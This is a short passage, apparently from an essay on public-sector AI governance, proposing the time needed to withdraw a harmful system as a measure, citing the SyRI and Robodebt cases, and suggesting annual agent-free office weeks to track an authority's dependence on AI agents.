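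The time it takes to withdraw a harmful system may be the most informative measure, because it bears directly on repair. In 2020 a Dutch court stopped the SyRI risk-scoring system, and Australia abandoned its Robodebt scheme after about four years. These older cases are mildly encouraging because both governments could still do the work without the software. An authority that uses AI agents could check whether it still can by having its staff run one office without them for a week every year. If the backlog from that week grew from one year to the next, that would be a measurable sign that the authority was losing its ability to work without the agents.
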